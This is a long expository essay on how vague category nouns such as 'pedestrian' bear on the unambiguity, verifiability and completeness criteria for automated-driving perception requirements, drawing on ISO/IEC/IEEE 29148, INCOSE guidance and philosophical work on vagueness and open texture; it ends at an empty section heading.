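# Vague category words in perception requirements: unambiguity, verifiability and partial specification

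## Perception requirements and the quality criteria of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148

A perception requirement states what a system must detect, classify or locate in its surroundings. The example used throughout is "The system shall detect pedestrians within 80 metres, missing at most 1% of them", where the system is the part of an automated car that senses the road.

Requirements engineering turns what people need from a product into statements that a supplier can build to and a customer can check. Two of its oldest rules are that a requirement must have only one interpretation and that someone must be able to establish whether the product meets it. Perception requirements make both rules harder to satisfy because they depend on a category word, an everyday noun that names the class of things to find. "Pedestrian", for example, has borderline cases that nobody has decided. In their literature survey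 *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) call "pedestrian" "an inherently unspecifiable concept".

### What a requirement is

The international standard on the subject is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, published jointly by two standards organisations (ISO and IEC) and an engineers' association (IEEE). The second edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions". In the running example, the need is that the car should not run people over. A condition is a circumstance under which the requirement applies, and a constraint is an external limit, such as a law or a budget.

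A note to the definition adds that a requirement expresses needs "in a very specific, precise and unambiguous manner". This is arguably more than a definition should do. An article in Communications of the ACM objects to another definition built the same way, using the analogy that a definition of speed should explain what speed is, not how fast you may drive. If unambiguity were part of the definition of a requirement, a sentence containing an ambiguous word would not be a requirement, and there would be nothing to assess. It is more useful to treat unambiguity as a quality that a requirement can have or lack.

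The standard also recommends sentence patterns. *ReqBrain* (2025), a paper on generating requirements with language models, reproduces two of them. The longer one consists of a condition, subject, action, object and constraint, in that order. The running example fits this pattern except that it has no condition. "The system" is the subject, "shall detect" is the action, "pedestrians" is the object, and the rest of the sentence is the constraint. "Shall" marks a duty, while "should", "may" and "will" are for other kinds of statement. *ReqSeek* (2026) points out that, besides using "shall", the sentence must set out an obligation that someone can verify.

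Engineers often separate what a system does from how well it does it. SEBoK's *Stakeholder Requirements Definition*, an article in an online handbook of systems engineering, follows the 2011 edition of the standard in calling these functional and performance requirements. It allows several performance requirements for one function. The running example has both kinds in one sentence. Detecting pedestrians is the function, and the 80 metres and the 1% are the required performance.

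### From the vehicle down to the detector

Engineers usually picture the process that produces the two numbers as a V. Going down the left arm, they break the needs of users and the public into requirements on the whole vehicle, then on its subsystems, then on single components. They build the components at the bottom. Going up the right arm, they assemble them and test each level against the requirements opposite it on the left.

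The 80-metre figure can be derived from a requirement that the vehicle be able to stop for a person on the road while travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. If the brakes slow the vehicle by 7 metres per second every second, the braking distance is 27.8² / (2 × 7), or about 55 metres. If the electronics need 0.8 seconds to detect the person and apply the brakes, the vehicle covers another 22 metres in that time. The total is 77 metres, which a cautious engineer would round up to 80. These figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is typical. The standard calls the result a derived requirement, with the stopping requirement as the parent and the 80-metre requirement as the child.

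Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, in *System Requirements Definition*, describe the step between levels as allocation, in which the team identifies each part of the system that helps fulfil the parent requirement and gives that part its own requirement. For quantities, this becomes budgeting. If a camera and a radar each miss 10% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, the two together miss 10% × 10% = 1%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a person whom one sensor cannot see may be hidden from the other too. Budgeted figures also depend on each other, so changing one forces a change to another.

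When requirements are passed down from one tier to the next, numbers are preserved fairly well, but it is less clear whether meaning is. Shahbeigi and Hawkins insist that the requirements at each tier must capture the intent of the tier above, and that a database link between parent and child requirements doesn't establish this; someone has to explain why the child is adequate. They find that neither of two existing safety methods, SACE for whole autonomous systems and AMLAS for their machine-learning components, gives detailed guidance on how to write a clear requirement for a learned component.

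"Verification" has two uses in the V-model. Verifying a product means showing that it conforms to its requirements, and NASA applies this to any element at any level of the system. Verifying a *requirement* means examining the sentence to see whether it is well-formed. Katz and colleagues add a third activity, requirement validation, which checks whether the sentence conveys the need it came from. Testing the running example against the criteria of 29148 is mostly requirement verification, while driving a car past a few thousand people and counting the misses is product verification. Snoderly and Faisandier stress in *System Verification* that verification runs alongside development from the start, so it is too late to work out what the requirement means once the car is finished.

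### What the detector takes in and puts out

The detector is at the bottom of the V, and in most current designs it is a neural network. It takes in an image as a grid of numbers (about 6.2 million for a colour picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels) and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class name from a fixed list ("pedestrian", "cyclist", "car") and a score between 0 and 1. The software downstream keeps only the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold. Other sensors, or a further calculation, supply the distance.

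No line of code in the network defines a pedestrian. The developers collect images, people draw boxes around the pedestrians in them, and training adjusts the network until its boxes resemble the hand-drawn ones. Shahbeigi and Hawkins see this as the main difference from traditional software, which works with fixed definitions of its concepts; a learned component instead has training data, whose labels may be inconsistent.

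To count misses, a tester compares the network's boxes with boxes that people drew on images the network has not seen. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes A and B is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

A box commonly counts as a match when this ratio reaches 0.5. The miss rate is the number of pedestrians with no matching box divided by the total number of pedestrians, so someone has to decide which figures in the image are pedestrians before anyone can compute it.

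The miss rate also does not count false alarms. A detector that reported pedestrians everywhere in every image would miss nobody and so meet the running example, but the car would be unable to drive. Lowering any detector's score threshold brings it closer to this behaviour, because it then reports more pedestrians. The example therefore needs a companion requirement that limits false alarms. This is one reason the standard has criteria for sets of requirements as well as for single ones.

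### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) belongs in the empty condition slot. The ODD is the range of conditions (road type, speed, weather, light and traffic) for which the developers designed a driving function. The 80-metre detection distance already depends on the ODD. On a wet road, where the same car might decelerate at only 5 m/s², the stopping distance at 100 km/h rises from 77 to about 99 metres, so a system that detects people at 80 metres detects them too late for the car to stop before reaching them.

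Whether a detector meets the 1% limit also depends on the mix of situations it encounters. For example, a detector that misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 3% by night would pass if 80% of the pedestrians it encounters are out by day, because its overall miss rate would be 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. If half are out at night, the rate would be 1.75% and it would fail. A requirement that doesn't specify the mix therefore leaves the permitted miss rate only partly defined. Kuwajima and colleagues, whose work the York survey reviews, argue that requirements for a learned component should include time of day, weather and road type.

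### Three standards for road vehicles

The criteria of 29148 apply to software and systems of any kind. Three further documents deal with the safety of road vehicles in particular.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, whether from a broken chip or a programming mistake. It grades hazards by their severity, how often people are exposed to them and how well people can control them, and it calls for stricter development for higher grades.

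ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function or its specification is inadequate for conditions on the road. For example, it applies when a detector works as its developers built it but overlooks a person in an unusual costume.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI elements in road vehicles and extends the ideas in the other two to parts that learn from data. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard.

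### The criteria for a single requirement

ISO sells 29148, and the free preview of the 2018 edition ends among the definitions, before the clauses on quality. The preview does show the headings of those clauses, which cover the characteristics of individual requirements, the characteristics of sets of requirements, and language. Readers without a copy depend on papers that report the wording and on a closely related document, the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), which uses the same nine names for the characteristics of individual requirements but explains them in its own words.

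The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 is current, and ISO/IEC/IEEE confirmed it in April 2025. By June 2026, a third edition had reached the committee draft stage and its comment period had closed. The new edition may change the wording of the criteria.

The nine characteristics are necessary, appropriate, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct and conforming. (*UOOR* (2025) lists a tenth, traceable, which is probably carried over from the first edition.) Five of them need only a brief explanation. A requirement is necessary if some need would go unmet without it. It is appropriate if its detail suits the level it addresses, so a requirement on the vehicle shouldn't prescribe the number of layers in a network. It is singular if it states one thing, feasible if the developers can fulfil it within their budget, schedule and technology at an acceptable risk, and conforming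 if it follows an approved template. It is debatable whether the running example is singular, because it combines a function with two performance figures. Engineers would have to judge from their data whether 1% is feasible.

**Unambiguous.** According to the summary of the standard in *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (2024), an unambiguous requirement is clearly stated, is understandable and "allows only one interpretation". Berry (2007), in *Requirements Engineering*, quotes nearly the same words from a 1993 IEEE document. INCOSE adds that the single interpretation must hold for "all intended audiences", which for a perception requirement means the people who label images as well as programmers, testers and perhaps a regulator.

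The running example has some ordinary ambiguities. It is unclear whether the 80 metres start at the camera or at the front bumper, and whether the 1% is a share of persons or of images. Suppose a child is in view for three seconds at 20 images per second, and the detector misses the child in six of the 60 images. The miss rate is then 0% if we count persons and 10% if we count images. A writer can remove ambiguities like these with an extra clause. But the word "pedestrian" may well have one meaning and still leave cases open, and it isn't obvious that a criterion about the number of interpretations covers that.

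*UOOR* traces **verifiability** to IEEE's 1998 guidance, which defines a requirement as verifiable if and only if some process can prove that the system satisfies it. According to *UOOR*, the 2018 standard offers little advice on how to achieve this beyond the remark that "verifiability is enhanced when the requirement is measurable". INCOSE's definition is less strict. It says the requirement's wording must allow verification "to the approving authority's satisfaction", which makes verifiability depend partly on who has to be satisfied.

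For many products the difference hardly matters. Katz and colleagues use the example of a coffee maker whose "warm" setting must be 96 ± 2 °C, which a thermometer can check. The running example also has numbers, but a percentage of pedestrians can't be measured as directly as a temperature. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) criticises criteria that look measurable but take percentages over unbounded spaces, and the pedestrians a fleet of cars will ever meet are roughly such a space. The same paper reports that the IEEE definition of "verifiable" requires a finite, cost-effective procedure, and argues that this definition admits requirements it should exclude. Including a number in a requirement helps, but it is weak evidence that the requirement can be verified.

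A single requirement is **complete** if it contains all the information a reader needs to understand it, according to *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements*. The older standard IEEE 830 applied the word to the whole specification document and demanded much more. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) phrases that criterion as a review question, which asks whether the document covers all significant requirements, all terms, and the "responses to all inputs". A detector's inputs are all the images a camera can produce, and whether anyone could specify the right response to each of them is in dispute. A team can still make a single requirement complete without specifying all those responses.

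A requirement is **correct**, in INCOSE's terms, if it is "an accurate representation" of the need, source or higher-level requirement it came from. This is easy to confuse with the correctness of a detector's output. Making a requirement less ambiguous can also make it less correct. For example, defining "pedestrian" as a person who is upright and walking removes many doubtful cases, but it also excludes a man who has fallen in the road. The requirement would then misrepresent the need, which was to avoid running people over, whether or not they are upright.

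### The criteria for a set, and items "to be defined"

A set of requirements should be complete, consistent, feasible, comprehensible and able to be validated. INCOSE lists the same five criteria and adds "correct", which it also applies to individual requirements. A comprehensible set makes clear what the system must do and how it fits into the larger whole. A set can be validated if someone can show that fulfilling it will fulfil the needs.

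To be consistent, requirements must not contradict each other, and INCOSE also wants each word to mean the same thing across the whole set. In a car, "pedestrian" may appear in the requirements for the detector, for the module that predicts where people will walk, and for the brakes. If the detector's team counts a person on a kick scooter as a pedestrian and the prediction team doesn't, the car can predict that the scooter will move at walking pace, even though each document looks fine by itself.

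A complete set of requirements contains no items marked "to be defined", "to be specified" or "to be resolved", but a team may clear such items in several rounds, within a time frame set by the risks and by what else depends on the answer. Katz and colleagues explain that "to be determined" stands in for a value that nobody knows yet, while "to be resolved" is written next to a value in which the team has little confidence. They recommend counting the placeholders to gauge how mature the requirements are, and warn against leaving them open once serious design work begins.

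The gauge works for numbers, because any reviewer would have noticed if the running example had read "within TBD metres". But nobody writes "TBD" beside "pedestrians", even though the question about the scooter is as open as a missing distance would be. A set of requirements can therefore contain no placeholders and still leave questions undecided.

### Wording to avoid

The standard also lists kinds of wording that tend to cause trouble. Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, took the list from the 2011 edition and turned it into eight "smells", surface signs of a possible defect that software can search for. Spoiled versions of the running example show what they are:

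- superlatives ("with the best possible range")
- comparatives ("better than the previous model")
- subjective language ("in a user-friendly way")
- ambiguous adverbs and adjectives ("almost always", "significant")
- vague pronouns ("it shall detect them when this happens")
- loopholes ("as far as possible")
- non-verifiable terms ("shall provide support for detecting pedestrians")
- negative statements ("shall not fail to detect")

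Femmer and colleagues built a tool that detects these and tested it on requirements from Daimler, the chemical company Wacker, a software firm and a university course. On average, 59% of its warnings were justified and it found 82% of the defects it was meant to find, though the results varied widely between cases. These rates are respectable for a check that runs while the author is still typing.

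In the running example, a strict reviewer would replace the final pronoun, "them", with "pedestrians", and a crude search for superlatives might wrongly flag "at most". Nothing else in the sentence matches the standard's list, which covers adjectives, adverbs, pronouns and stock phrases but not plain nouns. INCOSE's list of vague terms has the same gap. It includes words such as "some", "several", "adequate" and "reasonable", but no word that names a kind of thing.

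Two other INCOSE rules do apply to the noun. One is to define every term in a glossary or data dictionary. The other is to list the members of a set instead of using a group noun, which might mean replacing "pedestrians" with adults on foot, children, people in wheelchairs, and any other kinds the author can think of.

Suppose the example requirement is revised to remove the pronoun, measure the 80 metres from the front bumper, calculate the 1% over persons, and state the ODD as the condition. A second requirement limits false alarms. The revision leaves one everyday noun unchanged, and the question is which of the criteria the requirement can meet while it contains that noun.

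## Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

A reader can be unsure what "pedestrian" covers for several reasons, which call for different remedies. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. It is vague if it has one meaning that leaves some cases neither clearly in nor clearly out. It is general if it covers many different kinds of thing, which is harmless as long as it clearly covers each of them. It has open texture if, however carefully someone has defined it, an unforeseen case could arise that the definition doesn't settle.

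*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) distinguishes vagueness, ambiguity and generality using an invented word for whole numbers, "nice". If the only rules are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not, "nice" is vague because the rules don't cover 13, 14 and 15. Fine describes this as too little meaning. If one rule says a number is nice exactly when it is above 15, and another says exactly when it is above 14, "nice" is ambiguous because it has two complete meanings that disagree about 15. Fine describes this as too much meaning. With only the first of those two rules, "nice" is merely general, since it covers 16 and 16 million alike but leaves no number in doubt.

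### Ambiguity

The requirement "The system shall detect pedestrians and cyclists on the road" can be read in two ways. If "on the road" applies only to the cyclists, the system must also detect a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. If it applies to both nouns, the system may ignore that pedestrian until she steps onto the road. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) call this coordination ambiguity in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a handbook for people who write requirements or contracts. Their example is "young man and woman", where the woman may or may not be young. Splitting the requirement into two sentences removes the ambiguity.

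Single words can be ambiguous too. "Pavement" usually means the footway in Britain and often means the road surface in America, so a British reader could take a requirement to treat pavement as drivable space to mean that cars may drive on the footway. "Pedestrian" can also mean "dull", but context makes that ambiguity unlikely to confuse anyone who builds cars.

The test for ambiguity is to ask the author which meaning she had in mind. She can answer without inventing a meaning because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains, the candidates are all literal meanings of the word.

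### Vagueness and generality

Suppose a man is getting out of a parked car, with one foot on the road and most of his weight still on the seat. Asking the requirement's author whether "pedestrian" includes him probably won't help, because she never thought about such a case. In a 1902 dictionary entry, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called a statement vague when the speaker's habits of language do not determine what she would have said about a case like this. She can decide now, but she would be adding to the word's meaning rather than reporting it. The same difficulty arises with a person pushing a bicycle, who is on foot but has a vehicle with her, and with a child in a pram, who travels at walking pace without walking.

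New information also affects ambiguity and vagueness differently. A labeller who has marked a figure "pedestrian" will not reconsider on hearing that the word can also mean "dull", but she may well hedge on hearing that the figure is still half inside a taxi.

"Pedestrian" is general as well. It covers tall people, short people, joggers and people standing still, and all of them clearly count. Berry and colleagues give the example "Sue is visiting her cousin", which makes sense without the cousin's sex, and a listener who wants to know can ask. The test for generality is whether extra detail only narrows down the kind of pedestrian, without casting doubt on whether the person is one.

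Some doubts come only from poor information. It may be unclear whether a puddle 40 metres ahead is drivable space because nobody can see how deep it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a relative borderline case, meaning that a better method of inquiry would settle it. A depth gauge reading of 5 millimetres would settle the question, but at 90 millimetres the doubt may remain with nothing left to find out, and the puddle is then an absolute borderline case. A grass verge can also be an absolute borderline case, because it may be firm enough to carry a car and still be a place where cars aren't supposed to drive, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which of these matters more.

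### A kerb lowered one millimetre at a time

The sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap, shows why no amount of measurement would find the boundary. For example, a contractor might grind down a 150-millimetre-high kerb between the road and a paved forecourt, one millimetre at a time.

1. With a kerb of 150 millimetres, the forecourt is not drivable space for an ordinary car on the road.
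2. If the forecourt is not drivable space with a kerb of *n* millimetres, it is not drivable space with a kerb of *n* − 1 millimetres either.
3. Applying line 2 once takes us to 149 millimetres, applying it again takes us to 148, and after 150 applications the kerb is level with the road.
4. Therefore the forecourt is not drivable space even with no kerb at all.

The conclusion is absurd and line 1 is true, so line 2 seems to be at fault. But in ordinary logic, denying line 2 means accepting that there is some exact height, say 63 millimetres, at which the forecourt is not drivable, even though it is drivable at 62. Few people who know how to use the word "drivable" believe that either.

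A laser scanner accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre would not find this height, since the contractor already knows how high the kerb is at every stage. An engineer could record the force on the tyre and the jolt to the passengers at each height, but she would still have to decide how much of a jolt is too much. She might find the height at which the bumper hits the kerb. That is a real boundary, but it only determines whether this car can clear this kerb, and "drivable" in ordinary use involves more than bumper clearance.

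Adding a middle category, such as "doubtful" for kerbs between 40 and 90 millimetres, replaces one sharp line with two. It is also unclear where the doubtful cases begin, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Some philosophers regard higher-order vagueness as an illusion, but a labelling team would still have to decide where to draw both lines. The category may be worth having anyway, since confusing "doubtful" with "drivable" probably does less harm than confusing "drivable" with "not drivable".

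### Waismann on cases nobody foresaw

A team could at least settle the question for every kerb height by choosing a cutoff. In "Verifiability" (1945), the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that doubt can return even after decisions like this. He was arguing against verificationism, the view that a sentence about the world is meaningful only if observation could conclusively verify it.

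Waismann imagines saying that there is a cat next door, after looking at the animal, touching it and making it purr. The animal later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and the rules for using "cat" don't determine which, because nobody made them with such an animal in mind. Exact definitions don't remove the problem, because a substance could pass every chemical test for gold and also give off a radiation that no one has seen before. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes Waismann's conclusion that there will "always remain a margin of uncertainty".

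Waismann's German term for open texture was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English term. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people hesitate over real shades, whereas "gold" causes no hesitation now but could tomorrow. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture. Fine draws roughly the same distinction, noting that "bald" would have no borderline cases in a world where every man was either hairy or hairless, but could still acquire them.

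Suppose a definition written in 1990 described a pedestrian as anyone travelling on foot under their own power. It would have separated walkers from riders well enough. People can now buy motorised wheels that strap on over their shoes and make them walk faster. Someone wearing them is on foot, but only partly under their own power.

A word is vague if someone can produce a doubtful case. If every known case is clear, the word may still have open texture, and no review of the requirement can rule this out, because the reviewers would need to consider cases that none of them has thought of. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises Waismann's argument that no set of rules fixes the use of an empirical term for all possible situations.

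Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces open texture to Wittgenstein and prefers Wittgenstein's treatment of it. He objects that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. This distinction matters in perception because if a team can't classify a strange figure in an image that is too dark, the problem is missing information rather than the meaning of "pedestrian".

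### Sharpenings

Vague words are still useful, because many sentences that contain them are plainly true or plainly false. Fine's account explains how this is possible. A sharpening of "drivable space" is a way of drawing an exact boundary for it. One sharpening might allow kerbs up to 50 millimetres, and another up to 51. A sharpening is permissible only if it leaves the clear cases as they are, so no permissible sharpening allows a kerb of 150 millimetres. A statement is true if it holds on every permissible sharpening, false if it fails on every one, and undecided otherwise. On this account, the statement that a forecourt behind a kerb is drivable is true if the kerb is 2 millimetres high, false if it is 150, and probably undecided if it is 63.

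Related vague words have to be made precise together. Suppose a set of requirements treats "pedestrian" and "cyclist" as exclusive, and every permissible sharpening puts a woman pushing a bicycle in one class or the other. "She is a pedestrian" and "she is a cyclist" are then both undecided. But "she is a pedestrian or a cyclist" is true, because it holds wherever the boundary falls, and "she is both" is false. Fine calls logical links of this kind penumbral connections. Because of them, a requirement to detect all pedestrians and all cyclists clearly covers this woman, even though nobody has settled which class name the detector should give her.

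A rival theory assigns statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, which resemble a detector's scores. It works badly for this example. If each of the two statements is true to degree 0.5, the usual rule gives the "or" statement the higher of the two degrees, so it also gets 0.5, even though it is the only one of the three statements that everybody would accept.

On Fine's account, line 2 of the kerb argument is false because every sharpening has some height at which it fails. That height varies between sharpenings, so no particular height is *the* boundary. Critics find this evasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defender of the account who asserts that a threshold exists, then says he doesn't mean there really is one. Fine later became dissatisfied with the theory, and in 2020 he challenged the idea that there could be an isolated borderline case. The 1975 version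 holds up rather well as a model of requirements writing, since writers of requirements do choose boundaries.

### The epistemic view

The epistemic view holds that a vague word has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is. Timothy Williamson, who defended this view in 1994, thinks a population's overall use of a word fixes an exact cut-off, which is as hard to work out as the weather months ahead. He explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. If 63 millimetres were the greatest drivable kerb height, someone who judged a 63-millimetre kerb drivable would be right only by luck, because she would have said the same about a 64-millimetre one.

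Many people find it hard to believe that there is a hidden boundary at 63 millimetres. Supporters of the idea reply that it lets them keep ordinary logic, and that much of a word's meaning does not come from anyone's decision.

The two views differ on what a writer does when she puts a number in a requirement. On Fine's account, she fills a gap in the word's meaning, and every permissible number is equally faithful to the word, though some will be more useful. On the epistemic view, she will almost certainly miss the real boundary, so her requirement now describes something slightly different from drivable space. The epistemic view also implies that the original requirement had a right answer for every image, but a labeller has no way of discovering it. On either view, someone has to choose the number because no inquiry will supply it.

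Fine's account also makes it harder to say whether a vague word "allows only one interpretation". He writes that "vagueness is ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale", since a vague or ambiguous sentence is true when it is true on every way of making it exact. But he thinks we understand the two differently. He compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid on top of each other, and a vague sentence to one unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it.

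### How requirements engineers classify these defects

Kamsties and Paech (2000), in *Taming Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, count vagueness as a kind of ambiguity. They call a requirement ambiguous if it has multiple interpretations even for a reader who knows the context, including the rest of the document and the application. They distinguish vagueness from what they call genuine ambiguity, where a requirement has a discrete number of readings and no general meaning that covers them. A vague requirement has a general meaning, a continuum of readings and borderline cases. Their example is "a small group of human beings". If 100 people are a small group, it is hard to argue that 101 are not. They also say that nouns such as "user" can be vague, so their checklist covers plain nouns, unlike the standard's list of wording to avoid.

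Kamsties and Paech's condition that a vague requirement cannot be made precise is hard to accept as it stands. They classify a requirement with borderline cases that *can* be made precise as general. Fine says nearly the opposite, that a decision about language can close the gaps that vagueness leaves. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a committee can set a boundary for "drivable space" that no investigation will find. If such a decision counted as making a requirement precise, even "small group" would stop being vague once somebody could write "at most 12 people".

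The handbook by Berry, Kamsties and colleagues more cautiously describes vagueness and generality as "closely related to ambiguity". Of the two, it covers only vagueness, on the grounds that whether a general word seems ambiguous depends on what the writer and reader expect. It calls a requirement vague if it is unclear how to measure whether a product fulfils it. This definition suits the handbook's example, "fast response time", but suits the running example less well, because a miss rate looks measurable even though "pedestrian" is vague.

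Other authors use the term "ambiguity" differently. *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement* lists six types of ambiguity, and vagueness isn't among them. Tjong, Hartley and Berry accept that ambiguity and imprecision are different phenomena but use "ambiguity" for both, because the difference has no effect on their rules for writing requirements.

The difference does affect how reviewers find the defect. Berry and colleagues discuss a test in which ten people each interpret a sentence. If they give more than one interpretation, the sentence is probably ambiguous, though an eleventh person might still find another reading. The test should work well on "pedestrians and cyclists on the road". With "pedestrian", all ten might answer "a person on foot" and disagree only when someone shows them the man halfway out of his car. Reviewers looking for vagueness therefore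 need to examine cases as well as sentences.

They also need to know the application. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, report one document with 4 purely linguistic ambiguities and 54 that depended on context. A contextual example from another project is a rule to shut off the pumps when "the water level" stays too high for four seconds. Readers can see the ambiguity only if they know that the tank has waves, which make the mean level differ from the minimum level.

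Once reviewers find an ambiguity, the author can usually remove it by saying what she meant. For a borderline case, she may not have intended either answer, in which case the team must agree on who has the authority to decide.

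## Whether a definition can make "pedestrian" unambiguous

When a requirement contains a vague noun, "only one interpretation" can mean two things. On the one-sense reading, the requirement is unambiguous if every competent reader gives its words the same meaning. On the one-boundary reading, readers must also agree on exactly which things the words cover.

The running example can pass on the one-sense reading, since a programmer, a tester and a regulator will probably all take "pedestrian" to mean a person on foot. It fails on the one-boundary reading as soon as they disagree about whether a man halfway out of his car is a pedestrian. In Fine's terms, the one-boundary reading requires a single sharpening, but ordinary usage permits many.

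### Which reading ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 supports

The phrase "allows only one interpretation" fits either reading, and the standard's list of wording to avoid gives some support to both. It includes "significant" and "almost always" as ambiguous adjectives and adverbs, but their problem is vagueness. Readers know what "significant" means but not where it starts to apply. So the list is meant to exclude some words that have only one sense. But it doesn't cover plain nouns, and if it did, requirements would be almost impossible to write. "The door shall unlock when the driver pulls the handle" contains three nouns, and a determined reviewer could find borderline cases for each.

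The criterion's purpose is a better guide. In *Requirement representation for safety-critical and fairness aware automotive perception systems*, Jakobsson and Rohacova (2024) give the usual reason for wanting well-defined requirements, which is that they help prevent arguments about the delivered product. Agreeing on a single sense of "pedestrian" does not prevent such arguments, because a carmaker and its supplier can both take the word to mean a person on foot and still argue about whether the detector missed 0.9% or 1.1% of pedestrians.

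But the one-boundary reading is too strict. Because of open texture, no definition decides every possible case, so every requirement containing an everyday noun would fail, and the criterion wouldn't help a reviewer. Its purpose seems to support a weaker reading, that readers should reach the same answer in the cases they will meet while building, labelling and accepting the product. Unambiguity then depends on the ODD. A requirement for a city-centre function has to settle whether someone riding a kick scooter is a pedestrian, though one for a motorway function can probably leave that undecided.

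### A stipulated definition

The obvious fix is to define "pedestrian". Czarnecki and Salay (2018) do this in passing in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, where the term covers every person within a road except riders and vehicle occupants.

This definition settles some cases. A woman pushing a bicycle along the road is a pedestrian because she isn't riding it. A construction worker standing in the road is also a pedestrian, whatever his reason for being there. A statue is not a pedestrian because it isn't a person.

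In other cases, the definition only moves the vagueness to a different word. The man halfway out of his car was a borderline pedestrian, and he is now a borderline "vehicle occupant". Whether a wheelchair user counts depends on whether a wheelchair is a vehicle. A child waiting at the kerb counts if "road" includes the footway, but that is an ordinary ambiguity that one more clause would remove. The definition replaces one vague noun with several, but it is probably still an improvement, because more of the figures a car meets fall clearly inside or outside the new words.

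A definition can also include rulings for particular cases. Under *non motorist type*, the Mass Crash Report Manual, which instructs people who fill in crash reports, says that someone thrown from a vehicle remains an occupant for the event that threw her out. If she comes to rest in the road and something hits her in a later event, she counts as a pedestrian. The person filling in the form can apply this rule because the crash is over and its stages are known. A detector that detects someone on the road cannot determine which stage she is in, and the car should avoid her in either case. The same instruction counts people in buildings as non-motorists, which makes sense for recording who was hurt when a car hit a shop, but makes little sense as a requirement for a camera.

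So people can stipulate an answer for almost any case that someone has thought of. But they do so for a purpose, and a definition borrowed from another field may fit the new field only by luck.

### The grounding problem

A more ambitious kind of definition would be one that a computer could apply to an image. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, start from an English description of an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and in a standing posture. They offer it as a sufficient condition, meaning that whatever fits it is very likely a pedestrian, although some pedestrians don't fit it. In logical notation their formula is:

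Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

Here, I is the image, ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there are". The last two clauses stop anyone from counting the same leg or arm twice.

The logical symbols are exact, but an image is a grid of numbers. A program must identify which numbers show a leg before it can check whether the grid satisfies the formula, and "leg" has no complete definition either. We could define it as a thigh, a knee, a shin and a foot, but then we would need to define those. The definitions would also have to cover artificial legs and legs hidden under a long coat. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem, after the question in cognitive science of how symbols become connected to what they stand for.

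The formula also loses some of the English sentence's meaning. Its list of connected parts leaves out the head, and it omits the standing posture. Read literally, it is true of an image with a headless body in one corner and a head in another, though nobody would read the English sentence that way. Formal notation makes it clear what a writer has written, but she can still write something she didn't mean.

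Salay and Czarnecki's solution is to use a notation closer to the image, such as a wire-frame figure of a body that a program can try to fit to the pixels. They mention that the Deformable Part Model, which treats an object as a set of linked parts, has detected pedestrians this way. However, its developers still train it partly on examples. The chain of definitions therefore ends in pictures labelled by people who already had to know what a pedestrian was.

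The regress matters less for human readers. An annotator (someone who draws and labels the boxes from which a detector learns) already knows what a leg is, and every dictionary relies on readers already knowing some of the words. The grounding problem is therefore a strong objection to expecting a computer to apply a verbal definition without examples, but a weak one to using definitions as instructions for people. Definitions used this way are limited by borderline cases.

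Another option is to choose a different noun. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers should use machine learning only where they can't acceptably program the function by hand. They think "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" can't be completely specified, but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" can, because a laser scanner or radar and some signal processing can find obstacles. Detecting all obstacles includes detecting all pedestrians, so the replacement is the stricter requirement. It is enough when the car only needs to avoid whatever is in front of it, but not when the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which of them is a person. Knowing this also matters in everyday driving, they add, because a pedestrian has intentions. Her next move is therefore harder to predict than that of an object that only obeys physics, and the car should plan more cautiously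 around her.

"Obstacle" is probably also not as exact as they suppose. A drifting plastic bag and a tuft of long grass can both show up on a laser scanner, and most drivers would drive through either one. A minimum size and density would settle these cases, but somebody would have to choose the figures, as with the height of a drivable kerb.

### When an exact definition is wrong

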